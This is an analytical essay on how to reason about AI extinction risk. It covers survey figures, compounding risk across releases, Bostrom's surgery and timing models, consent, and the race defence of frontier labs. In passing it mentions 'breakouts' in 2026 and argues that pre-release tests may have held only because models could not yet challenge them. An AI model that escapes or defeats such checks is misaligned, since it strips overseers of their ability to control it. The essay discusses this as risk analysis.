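In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, campaigners on the social effects of technology, asked audiences to imagine boarding a plane when half of its engineers say there is at least a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone. They said that AI researchers had given the same warning about AI.

Their figure came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey and matches the version of the question about losing control, which also had a median of 10% that year. The median on the broader question was 5%. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. "Half the engineers" is therefore near the top of the range. A fairer version would have half of them say at least 5%, but nobody would board that aeroplane either, given that airliners crash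 fatally only about once in several million flights.

The word "engineers" is more misleading. The survey respondents had published research at AI conferences, but most had no part in building the most advanced models. Aircraft engineers can also base their estimates on stress tests and a long record of crashes, while the AI researchers had nothing comparable. The analogy therefore makes the respondents' opinions sound like the results of an inspection. It is still a fair reply to anyone who claims that only outsiders worry about AI.

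### One pull of the trigger or many

An aeroplane passenger takes one flight, but AI companies release one model after another. If each release carries an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

Häggström criticises a simple use of risk thresholds on the grounds that risk accumulates across releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI development as a whole, but if every company applied that limit to each new model separately, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases. At 2% per release, the cumulative risk is 49.7% after 34 releases and 50.7% after 35.

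The calculation depends on the word "independent". Suppose instead that all the companies rely on the same safety method. There is a 10% chance that the method is flawed, and a flawed method fails in 20% of releases, while a sound one never fails. The first release again carries a 2% risk, because 10% of 20% is 2%. But the chance of catastrophe after n releases is now:

0.1 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

It can never exceed 10%, because nine times in ten the method is sound and no number of releases will make it fail.

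| Releases | Independent 2% risks | One possible flaw in a shared method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| 35 | 50.7% | Just under 10% |
| 100 | 86.7% | Just under 10% |

If the risks are independent, the eleventh release still carries a 2% risk after ten safe ones. If the releases share a method, ten safe ones lower the probability that the method is flawed from 10% to about 1.2%, and the risk of the eleventh release falls to about 0.24%.

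The risk in Russian roulette also depends on how often you spin the cylinder. If you spin before every pull, the risks are independent, and you are more likely than not to be dead after the fourth. If you spin only once, the bullet's position is fixed, and each harmless click makes the next pull more dangerous, until the sixth is certain to kill you. Surviving a pull therefore leaves the risk of the next one unchanged or raises it, depending on the rules, whereas with the shared safety method it would suggest a lower risk. Someone who compares AI development to roulette needs to say which of these cases it resembles, because the odds of the first pull don't determine how the risk changes afterward.

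AI may not fit any of these analogies, since the models keep getting more capable. Suppose the first release carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the risk doubles with each release. The chance of getting through seven releases safely is 88%, but the eighth alone carries a risk of 12.8%. Häggström worries similarly about the tests that companies run before release. In his view, they seem to have worked mostly because no model has yet been capable enough to challenge them seriously. If so, the good record so far is weak evidence that much stronger models will be safe.

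### Whether the numbers are too soft to use

All these calculations need a starting probability, and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that nobody has one. Shendruk calls Hubinger's 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". The odds of dying in a plane crash are based on more than a century of records, and rain forecasts are based on physics, but AI has never caused an extinction. She cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of existential risk have no special knowledge that makes their hunches better than anyone else's. In her view, pooling many experts' hunches doesn't help, because it only combines baseless numbers. Even the 2023 survey acknowledged signs that AI experts are not accurate forecasters.

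False precision can mislead. Tom's Hardware introduced Hubinger's figure as slightly lower than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs. The two numbers are of different kinds, because the Jets have played hundreds of games and anyone can check a season's forecast against the results. Numbers also change as people repeat them. Shendruk herself turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half.

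*The AI Risk Spectrum* replies that subjective estimates are still important for setting priorities, even though nobody can know the objective probability of doom. The estimates matter because a government has to allow AI development, restrict it or stop it, and each choice implies some view of the risk. A rough figure is enough for this. A government that would refuse any risk of extinction above one in 1,000 would make the same decision at 5% as at 16%. Its decision depends more on whether LeCun is right that the risk is below one in 10,000, and averaging everybody's guesses cannot settle that.

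Critics can fairly ask for an argument rather than a guess. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, they explained which materials could undergo fission and how a chain reaction would lead to an explosion. Nielsen gives three reasons why it is hard to do the same for superintelligence. If people can already describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't take a superhuman mind. A convincing argument would probably lead people to avert the danger. People who can think of a detailed route are wisely reluctant to publish it. These reasons show why the evidence might be thin, but they apply equally well whether or not the danger is real.

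The surveys show that many informed people do not consider the risk negligible, but they cannot establish whether AI development is more or less dangerous than one round of Russian roulette. The answer depends on which average is used, how the question is worded and who replies.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work could make things worse instead of improving the odds. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If you refuse, she will soon fall and break a few bones, but if you help, she will climb higher and the fall may kill her.

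Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go for the world.
3. Safety measures make us expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to safety in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

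The argument can succeed even if its first premise is too pessimistic and failure is not certain. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people, and safety work would postpone it until it killed a million. The work would then reduce expected deaths only if it also brought a better than 99% chance that no failure ever happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become so reliable, because it depends on fallible programmers, regulators and off-switches. It also requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. They argue that using AI to improve safety would not remove the problem, because even a brief period in which the power to harm got ahead of safety could be disastrous.

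The second premise is easier to attack, because it measures how the world will fare by the first failure alone. If AI killed 10,000 people and developers then carried on, the failure that kills a million could still follow, and refusing the safety measures would have saved nobody. The paper discusses a similar example, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town becomes the first target, but it is plainly the right thing to do. The paper answers that a small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one, and concedes that such cases are complicated.

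They also argue that if withholding chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every later climb. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas AI developers would keep their models, computers and knowledge after a failure, so the next one could be worse. An early disaster would therefore help only if it made people stop or become much more careful. The breakouts of summer 2026 were far too small to test this, but no named delay followed them, which is not encouraging.

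Hunt reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he guesses that research might raise the chance of a safely aligned AGI from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. At those odds, safety research would mainly encourage people to continue developing AI. His conclusion depends on that guess, and hardly anyone in the surveys is so pessimistic.

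The climbing analogy also shows a limit of the argument. Above a certain height any fall is fatal, so more chalk cannot make the result worse and only keeps the climber alive longer. Cappelen and colleagues accept this for climbing but note that an AI might do worse than kill everyone, for instance by torturing people indefinitely. They also accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber can grab them while falling as well as while climbing. By the same reasoning, their argument is strongest against work that only makes powerful AI seem safe enough to keep building, and weakest against work that would also limit the damage when a system fails.

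## Weighing what the gamble could win: roulette or surgery

An operation with a one-in-six chance of killing the patient is as likely to kill as a round of Russian roulette, but a patient with months to live may be wise to have it. Bostrom (2026) therefore rejects the roulette comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and prefers to compare AI development to risky surgery.

Bostrom's patient has advanced heart disease. Without a bypass, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death but offers many more years in better health. Whether to have it, and when, depends on the patient's attitude to risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. In the AI case, the disease stands for ageing and all other causes of death,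 which together kill about 170,000 people a day, and the hoped-for cure is medicine that superintelligence would develop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

Unlike someone who declines to play Russian roulette, a heart patient who declines surgery is still ill. Anyone who uses the surgery analogy therefore has to estimate what happens without superintelligence. Bostrom makes this estimate in years of life. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and sets aside what he calls arcane matters, such as the moral status of digital minds.

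### How much risk a longer life would justify

People worldwide live about 73 years, and their median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. Anyone who kept that death rate for good could expect to live about 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. Suppose superintelligence would make this possible, but launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching then raises average life expectancy if:

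(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of survival, 1 − x, must exceed 2.9%, so launching raises life expectancy at any risk below about 97%.

The general version also allows for a better life afterwards. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after, the condition is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

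If people could expect only 60 years after the launch instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would rise to 67% if those years were also twice as good.

The 97% limit depends on treating the 1,390th year of life as no less valuable than the next one. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot, though the gamble leaves their life expectancy unchanged. He therefore adds a discount rate, usually 3% a year, which makes distant years count for less. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years at full value, and 40 are worth about 18. He also tries a version in which each extra year adds less to the value of a life. Applying his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching gives these limits:

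| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years afterwards, all years count equally | 97% |
| 60 years afterwards, all years count equally | 33% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with each extra year adding less | 61% |
| 60 years, 3% discount rate, no better life | 15% |

Most of these limits are far higher than the risks researchers estimated in surveys. The last limit is slightly below the 2023 survey's mean of 16.2% but three times its median of 5%. So when the benefit is modest, the decision again depends on the odds, and on whether someone trusts the mean or the median.

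### When to operate

A patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose the risk is 50% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting another year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which outweighs the deaths of 2.5% of people in the meantime. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year lowers it by only one point, and waiting does more harm than good.

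The best moment to launch comes when the two effects balance. Rearranging Bostrom's solution gives the risk at that moment:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here r is the continuous rate of safety progress, which is about 0.105 when the risk falls by 10% a year. The formula then gives a risk of 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level, and one that starts at 20% takes eight months. If the risk starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

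Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. When progress is fast, it is worth waiting until the risk is very low, but the wait is short. When progress is slow, waiting achieves so little that even a high risk is acceptable. At 1% a year, p* is 69%, so someone facing a 50% risk should launch immediately. Waits are long when the rate of progress is between these extremes, or when the starting risk is extremely high.

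The tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show the pattern. The "full" columns add the 3% discount rate, a life twice as good, and a declining value for extra years:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20%, simple | Starting risk 20%, full | Starting risk 50%, simple | Starting risk 50%, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
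| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 1.1 years | 9.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 9 months | 11.9 months | 11.3 months |

Launching would still be dangerous after these waits. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best plan in the full model is to launch after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 20.6%, higher than the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. Bostrom would accept such odds if his assumptions held, so his disagreement with people who use the roulette comparison is about what the gamble could win and what happens if no one takes it.

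### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the simple model, safety research always advances at the same pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help. In one scenario, he assumes the risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. If AGI already existed, the best pause before releasing it would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more.

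He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be prepared to slow down before they deploy it fully. If AGI is ten years away and safety work before then reduces the risk by only 5% a year, it would be best to skip the ten years, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years before full deployment. This holds even for a starting risk of 50%.

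The advice depends on the pause happening. At the rates in that scenario, a pause of 1.3 years would cut a 50% risk to about 26%, and ten years of slow safety work with no pause would cut it to about 30%. A developer who hurries and then cannot pause launches at the full 50% risk. Bostrom concedes that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of their rivals, so the leader has little room to pause alone. The case for hurrying also depends on his guess about how quickly safety research would advance with a real AGI to study.

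Bostrom also models safety tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails such a test one time in five, and the developer launches sooner after passes and later after failures. When AGI is available at once and the starting risk is unknown, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The improvement is small because he assumes crude tests that barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay after a failure.

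### Growth, death rates and extinction

Economists had already asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for the sake of growth. In a 2024 paper, Charles Jones studied a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, the planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner tolerates much more risk if AI lowers death rates.

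Suppose, for example, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption. Suppose they now value it at six times. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown about 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%, even though the growth rate and yearly risk are the same.

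Someone who is already rich gains little from another doubling of income but may want a longer life as much as anyone. By Bostrom's formula, halving the death rate would double life expectancy and justify a one-off risk of up to 50%, however rich people already were. A forecast of cures therefore supports a gamble with extinction much more strongly than a forecast of faster growth alone.

Binder's simpler model, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, leaves out growth. It compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Waiting makes sense as long as the chance of a safe launch rises by a larger percentage each year than the chance of surviving until launch falls. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, the launch risk starts at 20%, and safety work reduces it by 10% a year. The best wait is then about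 29 years, when the launch risk is just under 1%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best wait in Bostrom's simple model is eight months.

The difference comes from what each counts as a harm from delay. Bostrom counts every death from old age and disease, which he puts at 2.5% of people a year, while Binder counts only the end of humanity. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes Binder's long-run approach and concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if AI accounts for a large part of it, and to raise it if AI accounts for a small part. It adds that a war during the delay could make AI more dangerous, while enhancing human intelligence could make it safer.

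Concern for the long run can be a reason not to delay. According to Bostrom's survey of this literature, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity can already build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. On his argument, faster economic growth could shorten this dangerous period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised near-term risk.

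### People who do not exist yet

Unlike a failed operation or a crashed taxi, extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom's person-affecting view gives no weight to that loss, though he argued in 2003 that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the passage where Bostrom restricts the analysis "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere results of a calculation. Häggström adds that the thought of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares.

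Commenting on the forum version, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the person-affecting view to that of someone who wants to avoid death and does not mind killing other people to do so. Habryka argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. Others replied that the view need not be selfish, since many altruists sincerely believe that helping people who exist matters more than creating new happy ones.

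In this exchange, Bostrom conceded that he was not defending the person-affecting view as a complete ethics, writing, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance". He defended it as one element of a more complex ethics, worth examining separately. He also argued that governments act more like servants of their living citizens than neutral guardians of everyone who might ever be born, since they spend far more on the present population than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste.

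Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everybody became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live a happy life. This is the better argument, because even a little concern for the future changes the result. One reader recalculated Bostrom's simple model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. In every combination in that table, the wait grew by at least four years.

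The paper's presentation also drew a complaint from Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, who expected people to quote the surgery metaphor and the harbour slogan without the assumptions behind them. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The abstract opens with the unqualified claim that developing superintelligence resembles surgery rather than roulette, and the person-affecting view appears only in the second sentence. The economics blog Marginal Revolution introduced the paper by reproducing the abstract in its post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), so its readers met the comparison first. Bostrom warns that the analysis supports no particular policy on its own, but only near the end of the paper.

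### Whether success would bring 1,400 years

A surgeon can usually say how long earlier patients lived after the same operation. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence, and the 1,400-year life expectancy is an assumption about what it could do for medicine. When readers called the figure arbitrary, Bostrom agreed he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

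One of those readers claimed that a lifespan of a million or a billion years would make the model favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. That is true of the now-or-never choice but not of the timing model. If people never died after a successful launch, the 9.4-year wait for a starting risk of 50% would shrink only to 9.1 years. Once the possible gain is very large, the decision depends on the chance of living to receive it, which waiting can improve.

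The result depends much more on whether a launch that kills nobody would deliver the extra years. Suppose there is only a 10% chance of that, and people otherwise live out their 40 years. The average remaining life after a safe launch is then 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 77%. Adding a 3% discount rate lowers it to about 7%. Someone who shares those doubts and discounts the future at that rate should refuse the gamble at the risk many researchers expect, even on a person-affecting view.

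The extra years might also go to very few people. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours. Bostrom's average assumes that everyone benefits. Another reader described a world in which the powerful control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude. Bostrom's models include no outcomes worse than death, and adding them would make the gamble less attractive.

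Some readers doubted that most people want to live for centuries, given how little societies spend on extending life. Bostrom's paper offers some evidence that old people value further life more than others suppose. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That shows a strong wish to live another year, but it is weak evidence of how much they would value another thousand.

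### Ninety-seven deaths in a hundred

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe in the model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A 97% chance that everyone dies has the same effect on average life expectancy as the certain death of 97% of people. A reader of the forum version asked what we would think of someone who openly proposed killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares at all about later generations, a 97% chance that everyone dies is even worse, because the openly proposed killing would leave about 240 million people who could have descendants.

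Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to say it shows a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the benefits are distributed, for example. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, even if the numbers match. Egalitarians may also object to the second deal because it leaves some people dead and others with centuries to live, whereas everyone meets the same fate in the first.

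These replies weaken the comparison between the two deals but also limit what the 97% figure can support. If distribution and how people die both matter, a gain in average life expectancy does not by itself justify a launch. The reader pointed out that the same problem affects the more careful models, which often favour launching at a substantial risk. A 20% chance of extinction, for instance, corresponds to the certain death of 1.6 billion people.

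### Whose operation it is

Heart patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery. Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis lets a utilitarian planner choose the date and ignores what the patient wants. People may want their children to have happy lives, or want to live in a world they understand, and years of life do not measure either. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs, and that the same analysis is useful for AI regardless of who should decide. He also thought people's concern for the young, who have time to wait, might roughly cancel out their concern for ageing parents, who do not.

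That is a fair defence of the calculations. But the surgery analogy sounds reasonable partly because the patient who might die agreed to the operation, while a company that launches a superintelligence also decides for people who would have refused the risk.

Many people would have good reason to refuse, because the best launch date differs from person to person. The simple model treats each person's yearly risk of death as constant. If the starting risk is 40% and safety progress is 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live does best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait more than ten years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. He argues that the best date becomes earlier if policy gives extra weight to the worst off. A young, healthy person is then being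 asked to accept a higher risk for the benefit of others, which surgeons do not ask of their patients.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

The heart patient has months to live, while the average person has 40 years. For most people, building superintelligence is therefore more like elective surgery, where a delay does little harm, than an urgent bypass.

Bostrom's simple model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. With a death rate of 0.8% and a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after nearly 11 years, when the risk is about 6%, instead of after the eight months given in the table.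 The true figure is somewhat lower than 11 years, because the death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged, but it is still many times longer than eight months.

A patient may also find another treatment. In the scenario where AGI already exists and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years if medicine reduced death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch. It would grow to 14.9 years if people also discounted the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. Readers complained that Bostrom calculates the effect of such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing the dead for later revival, would justify waiting longer, but thought longevity medicine had advanced slowly and few people would choose to be frozen. He also accepted that if humanity became safe individually and collectively,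 the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

In the model, safety work lowers the risk during a delay, so a recommended wait of 9.4 years becomes 8.4 years after the first year. Another reader had suspected that the recommended launch date would instead keep moving back forever. Bostrom considers endless delay more realistic if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, since each new group of leaders may then postpone the launch again.

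Bostrom's main argument against long pauses is that governments may carry them out badly. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or turn into a permanent ban. Computing power could also keep growing during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. One reader objected that most of these are examples of a failed pause, and that a successful one would also halt progress in chips and algorithms. Both sides need evidence about how likely each kind of failure is. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, and the calculations that favour short waits do not include them.

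## Who may take the risk, and whether abstaining would remove it

A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without consent does wrong even if the operation succeeds. Critics make a similar complaint about AI companies, which have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. The companies mainly answer that abstaining would not make anyone safer, because a less careful rival would build the same system.

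### Asking eight billion people

Consent works in medicine because an operation mainly endangers one person, who can hear how earlier patients fared and then decline. With superintelligence, there are no earlier cases to report, and people who decline the risk are still exposed to it.

A universal veto would not solve the problem because, as Häggström explains in discussing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's work, it would in effect prohibit every project that affects many people. Even if 99.9999% of humanity agreed to a new technology, the remaining 8,000 people could still stop it. But if objectors cannot stop it, Hansson would not call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong discussed the same difficulty for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. People who object to cooling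 the Earth would still have to live in the cooler climate. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to deploying superhuman AI, since a single project could affect virtually everyone.

Häggström proposes collective consent instead. In 2025 he asked for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it, and he saw no sign of either. In 2026 he set the standard as consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks the companies need democratic permission even if nobody dies, because success would still upend jobs and the rest of society.

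No institution can hold such a vote, and national elections are a poor substitute. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the American midterms of November 2026 as defined in part by a backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence. But Americans make up about 4% of humanity, and a vote against a data centre doesn't show what chance of extinction the voter would accept. Even if a worldwide vote were held and 60% agreed, 3.2 billion people would face a risk they had not accepted. Democracies routinely impose taxes and speed limits on dissenters, who can campaign to repeal them, but extinction would be irreversible.

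A majority that voted to wait would also impose a risk on others, since on Bostrom's calculation the old and the sick might lose their only chance of a cure. In medicine, leaving the patient alone is the default and needs no permission, but a supporter of rapid development can ask why the same should hold for humanity. One good reply is that a failed launch would kill people who are alive now, while waiting withholds a treatment that doesn't exist yet. That is a reason to ask the developers, rather than their critics, to obtain consent, but waiting would still put the old and the sick at risk.

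### The Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson named a personal risk threshold after Faust, who in the legend trades his soul to the devil for knowledge. The threshold is the highest probability of existential catastrophe someone would accept in exchange for what AI might bring. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson describes the prize as "learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions" and writes that his own threshold "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. Häggström reports another reason given for taking the risk, which is that AI might prevent the many other disasters that threaten humanity.

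A 2% chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström is wary of deciding by expected deaths alone when the probability is tiny. A one-in-a-million risk still means 8,000 expected deaths, but decision theorists disagree about how to weigh minute chances of enormous harm. This problem hardly arises at 2%, since people routinely insure against smaller risks.

Some readers took the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the actual danger. He then supplied an estimate, and it was also around 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, joked about the method. He had taken the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might:

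√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

This estimate covers only the classic accident with a runaway system. Aaronson puts a much higher probability on an existential catastrophe in which AI is one of several causes.

Aaronson also thought AI at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it. This is a better argument for going ahead than the threshold. If AI adds two percentage points to the risk of extinction and removes two, humanity is no worse off and still learns the answers. But this argument holds only if AI is about as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it, and Aaronson gives no calculation to show that it is.

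People's Faust parameters differ, so a society needs a rule for choosing among them. Suppose five people would accept risks of at most 0, 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 10%. If all five must agree, the limit is zero. If a majority decides, the limit is 1%, because three would accept that much. If any one person can go ahead alone, the limit is 10%. Frontier AI development is closest to the last case, since the developer with the highest tolerance can proceed whatever the others think.

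Häggström guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He is a committed advocate of restraint, and his guess is no substitute for a poll. A useful poll would have to state the odds, the benefit and what happens if people refuse the risk, because someone who refuses a 1% risk might accept it if the alternative were a 2% risk.

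### If others will build it anyway

Developers claim that the alternative is worse. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused labs at the frontier than without them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. He rejects the comparison to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. AI can also help defend against systems that other people build carelessly.

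He is right that the odds can change, unlike those of a revolver with one loaded chamber. But this doesn't answer the complaint about consent. A player who can remove some of the bullets still needs a reason to point the gun at strangers. Amodei's reason is that Anthropic's existence can make the overall risk lower than it would otherwise be.

Whether it does depends on what happens to the rivals. Suppose a rival's project carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and the careful lab's project carries 5%. If the careful lab takes the rival's place, the total falls from 10% to 5%. If both go ahead and their risks are independent, the world escapes only if both projects turn out to be safe, so the total risk is:

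1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

Other assumptions give other totals:

| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| The careful lab stays out and the rival goes ahead | 10% |
| The careful lab replaces the rival | 5% |
| Both go ahead, with independent risks | 14.5% |
| Both go ahead, and the careful lab fails only where the rival would fail too | 10% |
| Both go ahead, and the careful lab's example halves the rival's risk | 9.75% |
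| Both go ahead, and competition raises the rival's risk to 12% | 16.4% |

A careful lab that enters the race cannot be sure which of these it will bring about. Suppose it will either displace the rival completely or run alongside it with independent risks. It then needs at least a 47% chance of displacing the rival to leave the world no worse off. If it is certain to displace nobody, it must reduce the rival's risk from 10% to about 5.3% to offset its own.

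With more competitors, one lab's choice matters less. If five labs each carry an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 41%. If one lab halves its own risk and continues, the total falls to 37.7%. If that lab abstains and closes instead, the total falls to 34.4%, but it returns to 41% if an equally risky newcomer replaces the lab.

These cases also matter for consent. People who would otherwise never agree to a 5% risk of extinction could sensibly accept it in place of a 10% risk, but they have no such reason if the careful lab merely adds its own risk to the rival's.

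Any lab can use the same defence, and each is likely to think of itself as the careful one. Suppose two labs each estimate their own risk at 5% and the other's at 10%, and both go ahead for that reason. If one of them is right, the total risk is 14.5%. If both projects carry a 10% risk, the total is 19%.

### Replacing rivals or adding to them

If researchers, customers and investors moved to Anthropic and other labs did less frontier work as a result, that would suggest Anthropic replaces its rivals. New money entering the field, or competitors hurrying out their models after each Anthropic launch, would suggest it adds to them. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some of that money might otherwise have gone to other labs, but OpenAI and Google are still competing, so Anthropic has not purely replaced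 its rivals, and the defence has to rest on its influence over them.

Amodei calls this influence a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He admits that the influence is stronger when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

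The best public example came in September 2026. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access to its models similar to what its employees have, and Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). A rival copied a safeguard almost at once, as Amodei's theory predicts. But to offset its own 5% risk, Anthropic would have to make rivals much safer, and a promise to admit evaluators does far less than halve anyone's risk.

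Anthropic's critics say it has accelerated AI development more than its early supporters expected. A summary in the forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF* repeats the accusation that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models it described as being at the frontier. If the accusation is true, the company moved from a strategy that would have put little pressure on rivals to one that puts more.

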